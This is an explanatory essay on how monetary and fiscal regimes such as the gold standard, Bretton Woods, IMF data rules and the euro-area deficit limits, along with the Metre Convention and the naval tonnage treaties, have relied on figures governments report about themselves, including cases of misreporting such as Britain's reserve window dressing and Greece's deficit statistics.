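Under the gold standard, a government defined its currency as a weight of gold and bought and sold gold for notes at that price with anyone who asked. The American price was $20.67 an ounce from 1837 to 1933. Exchange rates between gold currencies hardly moved, because a merchant who was offered a bad rate could ship gold instead. Most major countries had joined by 1880, though no treaty required them to.

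Unlike the gold standard, the Bretton Woods system rested on a treaty, which 44 countries negotiated in 1944. Each member declared a par value for its currency in gold or dollars and kept its exchange rate within 1% of it. The United States exchanged dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, but only for foreign governments and central banks. The treaty also created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to members that run short of foreign currency. A member could change its par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the treaty didn't define. It also needed the IMF's consent once the total change exceeded 10%. When France changed its exchange rates in 1948 over the IMF's objection, the IMF barred it from borrowing until 1954.

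### A rule with an escape clause

Governments on the gold standard often suspended payment in gold, and some of them kept their reputation for honesty. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, explain this by describing the standard as a rule with an exception for war, which works like an escape clause in a trade treaty. Let h be the date a war begins, e the date it ends, and d a fixed period for recovery. The government exchanges its currency for gold at the fixed price at every time t except when

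h ≤ t ≤ e + d

After that it returns to the old price. A government that delays beyond e + d has broken the rule, even if it resumes later.

The exception let governments print money and borrow heavily in wartime, and the promise to restore the old gold price afterward made the borrowing cheaper. Suppose the pound falls to 80% of its gold value during a wartime suspension. An investor who buys a £100 bond with paper pounds gives up gold worth £80. If the government restores the old price before it repays the bond, the investor gets back gold worth £100, a gain of 25% on top of the interest. An investor who trusts the government to do this will accept a lower interest rate.

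| Country | Suspension | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1797–1821 | Return at the old price |
| United States | 1862–1878 | Return at the old price |
| France | 1870–1878 | Return at the old price |
| Britain | 1914–1925 | Return at the old price |
| France | 1914–1928 | Return with the franc at about a fifth of its old value |
| Italy | 1894–1927 | Return at a lower value |

Britain suspended gold payments in 1797, when fear of a French invasion led people to rush to withdraw gold. The suspension was expected to last a few months. After the war ended in 1815, the Bank of England asked for further delays, which Bordo and Kydland count as departures from the rule. Parliament set a timetable for resuming payments in 1819 and kept to it, although falling prices were hurting farmers and Birmingham manufacturers. In the United States, the law to resume payments passed Congress by a majority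 of one.

Investors seem to have believed the American promise. Bonds payable in paper dollars carried lower interest than bonds payable in gold, which made sense only if buyers expected the paper dollar to rise. Italy, which was off gold more often than not, had a worse reputation. While the lira was off gold from 1866 to 1883, the Italian government paid over two percentage points a year more than France to borrow. The gap almost disappeared while Italy was back on gold from 1884 to 1894.

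Bordo and Kydland acknowledge that a suspension within the rule is hard to distinguish from a government abandoning gold. Unlike their account, *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable Monetary Policy* treats the return to gold as a choice that the government still had to make. The close vote in Congress supports that reading. Even so, the war exception made a promise to return easier to believe, because everyone could see when a war began and ended and knew the price to which the government had promised to return.

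### Why the promise weakened after 1918

The economic historian Barry Eichengreen attributes the stability of the pre-war gold standard to credibility and cooperation. His 1989 paper, *The Gold Standard Since Alec Ford*, argues that investors bought a weak currency because they expected its central bank to defend it, and that their purchases provided much of the support it needed. If a currency has slipped 0.5% below its official value, an investor who is certain it will recover can buy it and gain 0.5%. But a chance of about one in forty that it will instead be devalued by 20% is enough to make the purchase unprofitable on average, so a small loss of confidence can turn buyers into sellers.

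Central banks also helped one another. In 1890, when the London bank Barings nearly failed, the Bank of England borrowed £3 million in gold from the Banque de France. Investors knew that such help was available, so central banks seldom needed it.

In *Golden Fetters* (1992), Eichengreen argues that the First World War damaged the credibility and cooperation that the gold standard relied on. More people could vote, and trade unions and labour parties had become stronger, so investors could no longer assume that a government would accept high unemployment to protect its gold. Central banks therefore needed more help from abroad, but governments were quarrelling over war debts and German reparations.

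An Independent Institute review of Eichengreen's work gives less weight to cooperation and points instead to the growth of government. Keeping a currency on gold sometimes required the economy to contract. The private sector could bear the contraction when the state took a tenth of national income, but not when it took half. If this is right, foreign loans could have delayed the failures of the 1930s but not prevented them.

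The post-war system also depended more on trust between central banks. To economise on gold, many of them held part of their reserves in pounds or dollars. A central bank with pounds in London had a claim on the Bank of England's gold, as did every other holder of pounds. Bordo and Kydland add that the United States and France took in gold without letting it expand their money supplies, which forced prices down elsewhere.

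### Britain in September 1931

Banks failed in Austria and Germany in the spring and summer of 1931, and investors who couldn't get their money out of those countries withdrew money from London instead. At the end of July an official committee forecast a large British budget deficit. The Bank of England borrowed £50 million from New York and Paris, and the government then borrowed another £80 million. A dispute over spending cuts brought down the Labour government in August. In mid-September sailors at the Invergordon naval base refused to work over a pay cut, and foreign newspapers reported unrest in the fleet. By then foreigners had withdrawn more than £200 million since mid-July.

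A speech of 21 September 1931, reproduced in the World Gold Council's *After the Gold Standard, 1931-1999*, attributes the selling of pounds to political uncertainty, the naval unrest and public calls for inflation, and adds that some foreigners sold because they needed cash at home. According to Morrison, historians usually explain Britain's departure from gold by a combination of changed international conditions and the rise of social democracy. Morrison disputes that explanation and stresses the policymakers' ideas.

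On Sunday 20 September the Treasury announced that it would suspend the Bank's duty to sell gold "for the time being", in the words of the press notice published by The National Archives. Parliament passed the law the next day. By December the pound had lost about 30% of its value against the dollar.

Central banks that had trusted the pound lost money, and the Dutch central bank's losses on its sterling bills were severe. According to the World Gold Council, Belgium's central bank immediately exchanged its declared foreign currency for gold and accounted for most of the $184 million in gold that foreigners set aside in New York in eight days. These withdrawals spread the pressure to the United States, where the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 1.5% to 3.5% in October, in the middle of a depression.

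Sweden, Norway and Denmark left the gold standard by the end of September, and Japan left in December. The United States followed in 1933 and raised its gold price to $35 an ounce the next year. France stayed on it until 1936. Each departure hurt the countries that remained, because their exports became more expensive relative to those of countries whose currencies had fallen.

Britain never resumed payment at the old price. The 1931 wording resembled that of a wartime suspension, but there was no war whose end would set a date for return. After Britain left gold, its exports became cheaper, and the Bank of England cut its interest rate from 6% to 2% by the following summer. The government therefore had much less reason to go back than its predecessors had after 1815.

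### The London Gold Pool

Under Bretton Woods, private investors couldn't claim gold from the US Treasury, but many could buy it in London at the market price. In October 1960 that price briefly reached about $40 an ounce. A central bank that saw gold selling well above the Treasury's price of $35 might expect the Treasury to raise it, and would want to exchange its dollars for gold before that happened.

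Eight central banks formed the London Gold Pool in November 1961 to hold the price of gold close to $35 an ounce. They sold gold together when the price rose and bought it when the price fell. They initially committed $270 million, of which the United States supplied half, West Germany 11%, and Britain, France and Italy about 9% each. Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland provided the rest.

France became the main dissenter. In February 1965 President Charles de Gaulle attacked a system that let the United States pay its foreign debts in its own currency, and France exchanged nearly $900 million for American gold that year. It stopped contributing to the pool in June 1967, and the United States took over its share.

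Britain did more immediate damage. *The Gold Pool (1961–1968) and the Fall of the Bretton Woods System* (Bordo, Monnet and Naef, 2019) describes the pound as the dollar's first line of defence, because investors who saw one reserve currency fall began to doubt the other. In November 1967 Britain devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40. News of France's withdrawal came out days later, and investors rushed to buy gold. The pool sold about $3 billion in gold in four months, eleven times its members' original commitment. In March 1968 the members stopped supplying private buyers and let the market price float, while central banks kept trading gold with one another at $35 an ounce.

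### August 1971

The United States still had to pay gold to foreign governments and central banks, whose dollar holdings were outgrowing its gold stock:

| End of year | US gold at $35 an ounce | Dollars held by foreign governments and central banks |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $18 billion | $11 billion |
| 1964 | $15 billion | $16 billion |
| 1970 | $11 billion | $24 billion |
| 1971 | $10 billion | $51 billion |

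From 1964, the United States could not have paid all of these holders at once. Each then had to decide whether to convert before the others did. Let r be the yearly interest on dollars, g the percentage rise in the gold price if the United States stopped paying at $35, and p the chance that it would stop within a year. Gold pays no interest, so converting is worthwhile when

p × g > r

If r is 5% and the gold price would rise from $35 to $38, or 8.6%, a central bank should convert only if p exceeds 58%. If it expects the price to double, p need only exceed 5%. In 1970, a central bank that converted $1 billion would have taken about an eleventh of the American gold stock. That would have raised p for the remaining holders and given them more reason to convert, even if they all preferred the system to survive.

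Political pressure kept some governments from converting their dollars into gold. West Germany, which relied on American troops for its defence, promised in 1967 not to convert, so it kept the risk of holding dollars that France had reduced by converting.

By 1971 investors were exchanging dollars for German marks on a huge scale. West Germany let the mark float in May so it would no longer have to buy the dollars. On 15 August President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would "temporarily" suspend payment in gold. He also imposed a 10% tax on imports to press other countries to raise the value of their currencies. In December the United States agreed to raise the official gold price to $38 an ounce but didn't resume payment in gold. The main currencies were floating by March 1973. The IMF imposed no penalty on the United States, its largest member.

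### Bad policy, bad design or too little cooperation?

One explanation for the collapse is American policy. Inflation rose from between 1% and 2% a year in the early 1960s to nearly 6% in 1970, as the government paid for the Vietnam War and new social programmes. Gold at $35 an ounce therefore became a better bargain every year. Bordo and colleagues conclude that the pound's fall harmed the dollar so much because American policies were inflationary and not credible enough.

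The economist Robert Triffin had found a fault in the design by 1960. As world trade grew, other countries needed more reserves, which they obtained mostly by accumulating dollars. If the United States supplied the dollars, its debts would eventually exceed its gold, but if it didn't, trade would run short of money. Even if the United States had never lost an ounce of its $18 billion in gold, foreign official dollar holdings growing by 5% a year from $11 billion in 1960 would have exceeded it in about ten years.

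A lack of cooperation is a weaker explanation for the collapse. Central banks supported the dollar and the pound for most of the 1960s, and Bordo and colleagues rank the Gold Pool among the most ambitious examples of central bank cooperation in history. This support could also spread problems, and *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network* argues that mutual dependence made the system more unstable.

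Triffin's argument explains why a crisis was likely, though much of its timing was due to American policy. Official dollar claims more than doubled in 1971, far faster than growing trade required. With lower inflation the system would probably have lasted longer, but its members would still have had to raise the gold price or find another kind of reserve.

### Britain's false reserve figures

While defending the pound, the Bank of England also misled the public about how much gold and foreign currency Britain had. *It is only cheating if you get caught* (Naef, 2019) compares the published figures with the daily ledgers of the Exchange Equalisation Account, which held the reserves. The Bank kept the ledgers for its own use, so it had no reason to falsify them.

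The Bank published the account's assets without the loans behind them. Shortly before each reporting date it borrowed dollars, mostly through swap lines, which are agreements between central banks to exchange currencies and reverse the exchange later. The published total then included the borrowed dollars. The ledger entries for one such weekend in 1968 show the method:

| Date | Dollar reserves |
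|---|---|
| Thursday 30 May | £31.4 million |
| Friday 31 May, reporting day | £499.6 million |
| Monday 3 June | £499.6 million |
| Tuesday 4 June | £25.9 million |

Dollar reserves on the reporting day were sixteen times as high as the day before. Naef's chapter *The Consequences of the Devaluation* also uses the Bank's monthly letters to the Treasury, in which this "window dressing" peaked at $5 billion in May 1968. The overnight increase was only about $1.1 billion, so the larger figure probably includes loans that lasted longer. Other records show that after December 1967 Britain owed foreign central banks more than it held in reserves.

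The Federal Reserve supplied much of the money and knew how the Bank was using it. In October 1966 a Bank official told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that he needed about $500 million to show a slight rise in reserves. Some members of the committee that sets American monetary policy objected. One said Britain would do better to report accurately, while another feared that publishing a loss of $200 million would set off speculation. Because the committee considered overnight loans for this purpose unethical, a Bank memo recommended keeping each loan for at least 32 days, which made the borrowing look less like a trick. Before the Federal Reserve published its minutes for 1966, it let the Bank choose passages to delete.

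The Federal Reserve could have used its own records to expose the false figures, but it wanted to protect the pound and helped to hide the deception. This independent evidence was no safeguard while the Fed shared the Bank of England's interest in secrecy.

The deception probably had limited success. The Spectator (1968) reported in May that the authorities published whatever reserve figure suited them, and it described the overnight loans. After the devaluation, the price of pounds for delivery in three months was almost always below the official band, so investors did not trust the new exchange rate either. They knew the reserves were overstated but did not know by how much.

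### IMF penalties for false data

IMF members have to supply economic data, and the IMF's rules treat inaccurate data as a failure to do so. Under the IMF's *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024), a member that did its best with poor statistics has not broken the rules, and it gets the benefit of any doubt. If the IMF's managing director suspects a breach, the member has at least a month to answer before the case goes to the Executive Board. The Board can set a deadline for corrections and then censure a member that misses it. If the member still does nothing, the IMF can stop lending to it, suspend its votes after another six months, and begin to expel it six months after that.

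Borrowers face a quicker penalty. The IMF's *Misreporting and Noncomplying Purchases in the General Resources Account* lets the Board demand repayment, normally within 30 days, of a loan from the previous four years if the country met the conditions only because its data were false. The Board can waive repayment if the error was small or temporary, or if the country has since corrected its policies. In 2008 the IMF told Tajikistan, which had overstated its reserves, to repay within six months, allowing more time than usual because of the country's poverty and a humanitarian crisis (Bretton Woods Project's *IMF rebukes Tajiks over false information* (2008)).

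Argentina was the first member the IMF censured, according to RNZ's *IMF censures Argentina* (2013). Analysts accused its government of understating inflation from 2007, partly to reduce payments on inflation-linked debt. The IMF found a breach in July 2011 and censured Argentina in February 2013. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the statistics agency (IMF 2016). Argentina kept its vote throughout, although it had used false figures for most of a decade.

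Senegal's government, which took office in 2024, accused its predecessor of hiding debt. The old government had reported a deficit of 4.9% of national income for 2023, and the IMF now puts it at 12.3%, according to Africanews' *Senegal and IMF agree new $2.2 billion loan programme* (2026). The IMF suspended a $1.8 billion programme. Its staff agreed on a new one in September 2026, but in November the IMF still wanted Senegal to finish its budget plans, deal with the hidden debt and secure money from other lenders before the Board approved the new programme (Ncube, *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan*, 2026). The Board also has to decide whether to waive early repayment of the earlier loans.

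The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* (2026) states that the IMF relies on data from national authorities. The IMF had lent to Senegal based on false figures, which were discovered because voters replaced the government that had produced them.

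## Greek deficit figures and the euro area's fiscal rules

The euro area's budget rules also depend on figures that governments supply about themselves. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, EU countries must keep the government deficit, the amount by which a year's spending exceeds revenue, within 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), and government debt within 60%. A country must meet these limits to join the euro, although higher debt is allowed if it is falling fast enough. The limits cover regions, towns and social security funds as well as central government.

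Each EU country's statistical office compiles the deficit figures by which the EU judges that country's government. The offices send their figures twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which can question them and publish reservations about them. Until 2010, Eurostat had no power to audit the accounts behind the figures. Greece's statistical office was also not independent of the finance ministry.

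### The revisions of 2004

Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit of less than 2% of GDP for 1999. A new government took office in March 2004 and ordered an audit of the public finances. Its results, together with Eurostat's own inquiries, put the deficit above 3% in every year from 1997 to 2003. Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004) gives these figures, in percent of GDP:

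| Year | Deficit, original | Deficit, revised | Debt, original | Debt, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 108.2 | 114.0 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 105.8 | 112.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 105.2 | 112.3 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 106.1 | 114.0 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 106.6 | 114.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 104.6 | 112.5 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 102.6 | 109.9 |

Military equipment accounts for 90% of the deficit revision for 2000. Governments were supposed to record weapons when the supplier delivered them. Greek officials said they had full information on deliveries, but the deliveries were confidential and only a small part appeared in the accounts. The statistical office had also overestimated the surplus of the social security funds, using an old survey and fragile assumptions.

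Other errors looked more like clever classification. When a government buys shares, its deficit doesn't rise, because it receives an asset in return. Greece recorded money for state-owned companies as share purchases, which kept between 0.7% and 1% of GDP a year out of the deficits for 1997 to 1999. Eurostat found that EU grants for specific projects had financed most of these payments, and that Greece should have counted them as spending even under the accounting rules that applied before 2000.

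### The currency swaps

Greece also lowered its reported debt through a deal with Goldman Sachs that was probably lawful when it began. The deal used currency swaps, in which a borrower that owes dollars agrees to pay a bank in euros and the bank supplies the dollars. If a government owes $9 billion when a euro buys $0.90, its debt is worth €10 billion. If the bank agrees to convert the debt at an old rate of one dollar per euro, the government reports only €9 billion. The bank has in effect lent the government the other €1 billion, which the government repays through higher payments later.

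Goldman Sachs says its swaps of December 2000 and June 2001 reduced Greek debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP. The bank maintains that the deals followed Eurostat's principles at the time. That claim has some support, since the 2001 deal resembled an example in Eurostat's 2002 accounting guide, according to *Eurostat rules described 'Greek-type' swap*.

In 2008, Eurostat began requiring governments to show such swaps in their debt. Belgium, Italy and Poland, which had also used derivatives to improve their figures, corrected their data, as ForexLive reported from a hearing in the European Parliament. Greece did not report its swaps, and first declared the 2001 deal in February 2010. By then, a restructuring had raised the undisclosed debt from €2.8 billion to €5.1 billion, according to *Falsification of Greek public finance data*, a Market Oracle commentary that cites Eurostat's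 audit. Greece had at first exploited the definition, but its reporting became false when it kept using the old treatment after the definition changed.

### October 2009

In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 4.8% of GDP for 2008. After Eurostat doubted the social security figures, Greece raised the total to 5.0%, and Eurostat published the new figure without a reservation. On 2 October, two days before an election, Greece reported 5.6%. The opposition won, and on 21 October the Greek authorities revised the 2008 deficit to 7.7%.

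The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) judges the changes one by one. Between April and 21 October they added €6.3 billion to the 2008 deficit, mostly through these items:

| Item | Added to the deficit | The Commission's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Old hospital debts | €2,500 million | Wrong decision on method in the October revision |
| Transfer to a state company's pension fund | €710 million | Major doubts about the revision |
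| Tax revenue | €650 million | Probably an error of estimation |
| Interest owed | €450 million | Deliberate misreporting before the revision |
| Money moved between government accounts and counted as revenue | €300 million | Deliberate misreporting before the revision |
| Guarantees that the state had to honour | €218 million | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Payments from cancelled swaps | €210 million | Deliberate misreporting before the revision |

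The interest figure is the clearest case of falsification. The state accounting office's debt division had correctly calculated an adjustment of €495 million, but the office reported €45 million to the statisticians. The three items of this kind come to €960 million, or 15% of the revision. The Commission also found that the statistical office had deliberately left out about €1 billion of unpaid hospital bills from 2005 to 2008, although its own survey had recorded them. Greece had promised in 2005 that this would not happen again.

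The largest correction was also doubtful. The finance ministry ordered the statisticians to add €2.5 billion of hospital debts to the 2008 deficit, although nobody knew the true total and no evidence showed that the whole sum belonged to that year. A new government gains by assigning old bills to its predecessor's last full year, so the 7.7% deficit that replaced the false figure of 5.6% was not fully reliable either. The head of the statistical office complained to Eurostat of political interference. He said he first received figures that implied a deficit of 6.7%, was then told to wait until the accounting office had met the minister, and was finally ordered to send the new figures regardless of his objections.

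Investors were most alarmed by the change in the deficit forecast for 2009, which went from 3.7% to 12.5%. Eurostat doesn't check forecasts, and the Commission attributes this change to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. The difference of nearly nine points therefore doesn't measure how much Greece had lied.

### The final figure for 2009

In April 2010 the first actual figure for Greece's 2009 deficit was 13.6% of GDP. Eurostat expressed a reservation about the figure in its release that month, saying that revisions could add 0.3 to 0.5 points to the deficit and 5 to 7 points to the debt. Within weeks Greece had to accept €110 billion in emergency loans from other euro countries and the IMF.

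Eurostat then used new powers to examine the underlying accounts. It left Greece out of its October 2010 release and published the revised figures on 15 November. The 2009 deficit was 15.4% of GDP and the debt 126.8%, up from 13.6% and about 115%, according to City AM's *Greece’s 2009 deficit is revised up for third time*. Both revisions were well above the ranges Eurostat had warned of in April. The 2008 deficit figure had by then risen to 9.4%, nearly twice what Eurostat had accepted in April 2009. A spokesperson for the EU's economics commissioner called these the first Greek figures in five or six years without a "yes, but", according to Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010).

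### Could outsiders have found the false figures?

A government's debt should rise by roughly the amount of its deficit. Economists call the remainder the stock-flow adjustment:

Debt at the end of the year = debt at the start + deficit + stock-flow adjustment

An adjustment can have legitimate causes. Debt in foreign currency grows when the exchange rate falls, and a government may borrow to buy shares or hold cash. But these effects should partly cancel out over the years, so an adjustment that stays large and positive suggests that spending is missing from the deficit.

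Eurostat's tables make the check possible for Greece. On the original figures, debt rose by €6.7 billion in 1999 while the deficit was €2.0 billion, so the deficit left €4.7 billion of the rise, or 4.1% of GDP, unexplained. The gap in 1998 was 3.9% of GDP. Anyone comparing the debt and deficit figures could have seen that the gap needed explaining. But the gap is a poor measure of cheating, because the 2004 corrections closed less than a fifth of it in either year. It also misses unpaid hospital bills until the government borrows to pay them, which is when they enter the debt.

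Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, tested whether the relationship between deficits and stock-flow adjustments changed once the fiscal rules applied to the 15 countries that then made up the EU. They found that governments had begun to substitute adjustments for deficits, particularly for the part of the deficit caused by recessions, when cutting spending hurts most. Governments had an incentive to do this because the EU enforced the deficit limit more strictly than the debt limit. Because the result describes the countries as a group, it can't establish that a particular government cheated, and much of what it detects may have been lawful use of the definitions.

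Another test looks for invented numbers. In many collections of figures that span a wide range, the first digit d appears with a probability of

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the figures in many data sets begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9, whereas people who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits more evenly. In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), Bernhard Rauch and colleagues applied the law to the economic data that the 27 EU countries reported for 1999 to 2009. They measured each country's deviation with a chi-squared statistic, which squares the difference between the actual and expected count for each digit, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Greece deviated most among the euro countries.

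The paper appeared after the scandal, so it confirmed an existing suspicion. Romania, Latvia and Belgium also had unusual digits, but that is not enough evidence to accuse them of fraud. Even if all 27 countries were honest, a test that wrongly flagged one honest country in twenty would still flag one or two. The test can also miss common kinds of cheating. If an official reduces every figure by 20%, the digits still follow Benford's law, and a hospital bill left out of the accounts has no digits to examine. The test is best used to choose which accounts to audit first.

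### Why the warnings changed little

Outsiders warned about Greece long before 2009. In 2002 Eurostat forced the Greek office to reclassify several kinds of debt and spending, and Euromoney's *Rosy view gets a rethink* described Greek bankers and officials as unwilling to let the restatement spoil the country's success. Risk magazine's *Revealed* reported the Goldman Sachs swap in 2003. Eurostat nevertheless said it learned of the swaps only in early 2010, but one Goldman official contradicted this, according to Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps*.

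Eurostat visited Greece ten times between 2004 and 2009 and published five reservations. But the European Commission admits that the European system assumed good faith and made no provision for fraud. When Eurostat asked about hospital debts in April 2009, the Greek authorities sent health ministry documents certifying the figures, and Eurostat could not check the hospitals' books. The Commission had proposed in 2005 that Eurostat make in-depth visits to every member and that governments be required to give it the information it asked for. The members allowed visits only where Eurostat saw substantial risks, and confined them to "the purely statistical domain". A legal case against Greece, opened in 2004, ended in 2007 because Greece had fixed the specific errors in the case, although Eurostat knew that deeper problems remained.

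Lenders didn't act on the warnings either. For most of the decade Greece borrowed at interest rates only slightly above Germany's, perhaps because investors expected other euro countries to rescue it.

The EU had also been reluctant to enforce the limits against large members. France and Germany both reported deficits above 3% for 2002 and were heading for about 4% in 2003. Nobody seriously disputed the figures. The Commission recommended moving both countries to the last stage before sanctions, but on 25 November 2003 the finance ministers suspended the procedures against them. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004 but accepted that the ministers had no duty to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005, governments loosened the rules.

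Better statistics would not have changed the outcome in that case. The decision should have weakened Greece's motive for lying to the EU, since France and Germany had honestly reported 4% deficits and faced few consequences. But Greece had more debt and less influence than they did, and its government also wanted to impress voters and lenders.

### Audit powers and fines

In July 2010 EU governments gave Eurostat much of the authority they had refused it in 2005. The European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011) explains that Eurostat can now examine the sources behind a country's figures and how officials compile them. Intensive visits still require clear evidence of significant risks. According to International Business Times, Eurostat also asks all national offices to declare off-market swaps each time they report. Greece could have made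 a false declaration too, but Eurostat is now better able to check.

A 2011 regulation added fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for a country that misrepresents its deficit or debt, whether on purpose or through serious negligence. The EU's finance ministers imposed the first such fine in 2015, charging Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had failed for years to record some of its health spending. That was less than 1% of the maximum, partly because the regulation did not cover conduct from before it took effect. Spain challenged the fine at the Court of Justice and lost in 2017. In 2018 the ministers fined Austria €26.82 million because the state of Salzburg had left financial debts out of its accounts.

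These fines meant that a country could be penalised for false data even if it was not in breach of the deficit limit. But both cases concerned regional accounts, and the Spanish authorities had themselves told Eurostat about Valencia. The EU has not yet fined a national government that, like Greece's, was determined to conceal its own false figures.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece passed a new statistics law in 2010 and replaced the old office with an independent authority, ELSTAT. Its first president, Andreas Georgiou, had worked at the IMF for two decades. He took over in August 2010 and sent Eurostat the 15.4% figure that November.

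In January 2013 prosecutors charged Georgiou and two colleagues with inflating the deficit and so harming the state. Their accusers, who included a former member of ELSTAT's board, argued that the higher figure had justified harsher spending cuts. Eurostat had checked Georgiou's figures and repeatedly defended them. The suspicion was not absurd, because before he arrived a ministry had ordered €2.5 billion of hospital debts into the accounts without evidence. Judges dismissed the main charge more than once, but prosecutors had it reopened, and the case didn't end until 2019.

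A court convicted Georgiou in 2017 of sending the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. He received a two-year suspended sentence, which Greece's Supreme Court upheld in 2018. The European code of practice for statistics gives the head of a national office sole responsibility for deciding on methods and when to publish, so the court punished him for doing what the code required. In a separate civil case, a court found him liable for damaging a former official's reputation in a statement defending the figures. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that his criminal trial had been unfair because the Supreme Court gave no reasons for ignoring his request to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

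ELSTAT reported truthfully, and no later Greek government withdrew the figures. Eurostat's support protected the deficit figure much better than it protected Georgiou, who had signed it. Greek courts pursued him for years over the figure even though Eurostat had verified it, while no comparable prosecution followed the false reports that the Commission had documented in 2010.

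## Agreed units of measurement: the Metre Convention and the naval tonnage treaties

Greek officials and Eurostat could argue for years about which hospital bills belonged in a deficit. A length or a weight is harder to dispute, because anyone with a good enough instrument can measure it again. Even so, two treaties based on such units had very different results. Seventeen countries signed the Metre Convention in Paris on 20 May 1875 to keep their rulers and weights the same, and it is still in force. In 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to measure their warships in a common ton. By the late 1930s Italy, Japan and Germany had all declared ships to be much lighter than they were.

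### Comparing metres

The convention created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French initials). Member governments own it jointly and share its costs roughly by population. For decades a platinum-iridium bar in its vault defined the metre, and a cylinder defined the kilogram. According to the Wikipedia article *Metre Convention*, a London firm supplied 30 bars and 40 cylinders, and in 1889 the members chose one of each by lot as the international prototypes. The Bureau kept some of the others as working copies, and the rest went to member states, also by lot, as national standards.

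Under BIPM's *The Metre Convention and Annexed Regulations*, the Bureau periodically compares the national standards with the prototypes. Suppose it certifies a country's bar as 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) longer than the prototype. Years later the country sends the bar back, and it is now 5 micrometres longer. Either bar could have changed, so the Bureau also measures both against its working copies. If the national bar has grown by 3 micrometres relative to every copy, the national bar has almost certainly changed. The results also have to be consistent with one another. For any three bars A, B and C:

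A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

If A is 2 micrometres longer than B, and B is 1 micrometre longer than C, then A must be 3 micrometres longer than C. A laboratory that falsified one result would have to falsify others to match, including some produced by other laboratories.

By about 1990, the copies of the kilogram prototype had gained an average of roughly 50 micrograms relative to the prototype over a century. Comparison could not show whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter, because the prototype weighed exactly one kilogram by definition. The Metre Convention's members replaced the prototype in 2019 with a definition based on a constant of nature, as they had replaced the metre bar in 1960.

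According to the Belgian papers on the convention, reproduced by Unionisme.be, governments had to be able to check their standards against the prototypes at any time, however well made the standards were. The rules also protected the prototypes from the people in charge of them. Opening the vault required three keys, held by the head of the French archives, the president of the supervising committee and the Bureau's director, and the president and the director had to come from different countries.

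### Why a state gains little from a false metre

If a government secretly shortened its metre by 1%, railway track built to a gauge of 1,435 millimetres would be about 14 millimetres too narrow for foreign trains. Parts from its factories would not fit machines made abroad, and foreign customers would find its cloth short the first time they measured it. The country would be worse off than if it had complied, so the convention can work without a threat of punishment. There are small exceptions, such as customs duty charged by weight. A government would collect more duty if its kilogram were too light, but importers could expose this by weighing their goods against another country's standard.

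The BIPM rules penalise states only for failing to pay their contributions. A state that falls three years behind loses its privileges, and after three more years it loses its membership. A state can also leave with a year's notice, but it gives up its share of the Bureau and the prototypes. Its departure does the other members little harm because they still have a common metre.

### The treaty ton

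In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were entering a contest in battleship building that none of them wanted to pay for. The Washington Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set a ceiling for each power's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and another for its aircraft carriers:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
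|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

For capital ships this is a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Other warships, apart from carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years.

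A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so its displacement depends on what is on board. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". This weight included the ammunition, food and drinking water the ship would carry in war, but not its fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A ton was 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms.

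Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes the definition as a compromise. Suppose an American cruiser needed 2,500 tons of fuel to cross the Pacific and an Italian one needed 1,500 for the Mediterranean. If the 10,000-ton limit had included fuel, the American designer would have had 7,500 tons left for the hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italian 8,500. Because the limit excluded fuel, both had the full 10,000 tons, although the American still had to build a hull large enough to hold the extra fuel.

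No ship went to sea in this condition, so navies had to calculate the figure. The definition also left some room for judgement. A navy could declare that it intended to carry fewer shells in war than a ship's magazines could hold, which lowered the ship's standard displacement without removing any steel.

Each power had to tell the others the displacement, length, beam and draught (depth below the waterline) of every new capital ship and carrier, when it laid the keel and again when it completed the ship. The treaty gave no one the right to measure another power's ships. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study of arms control between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any of the naval treaties had considered an inspection body.

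### Lawful ways round the limits

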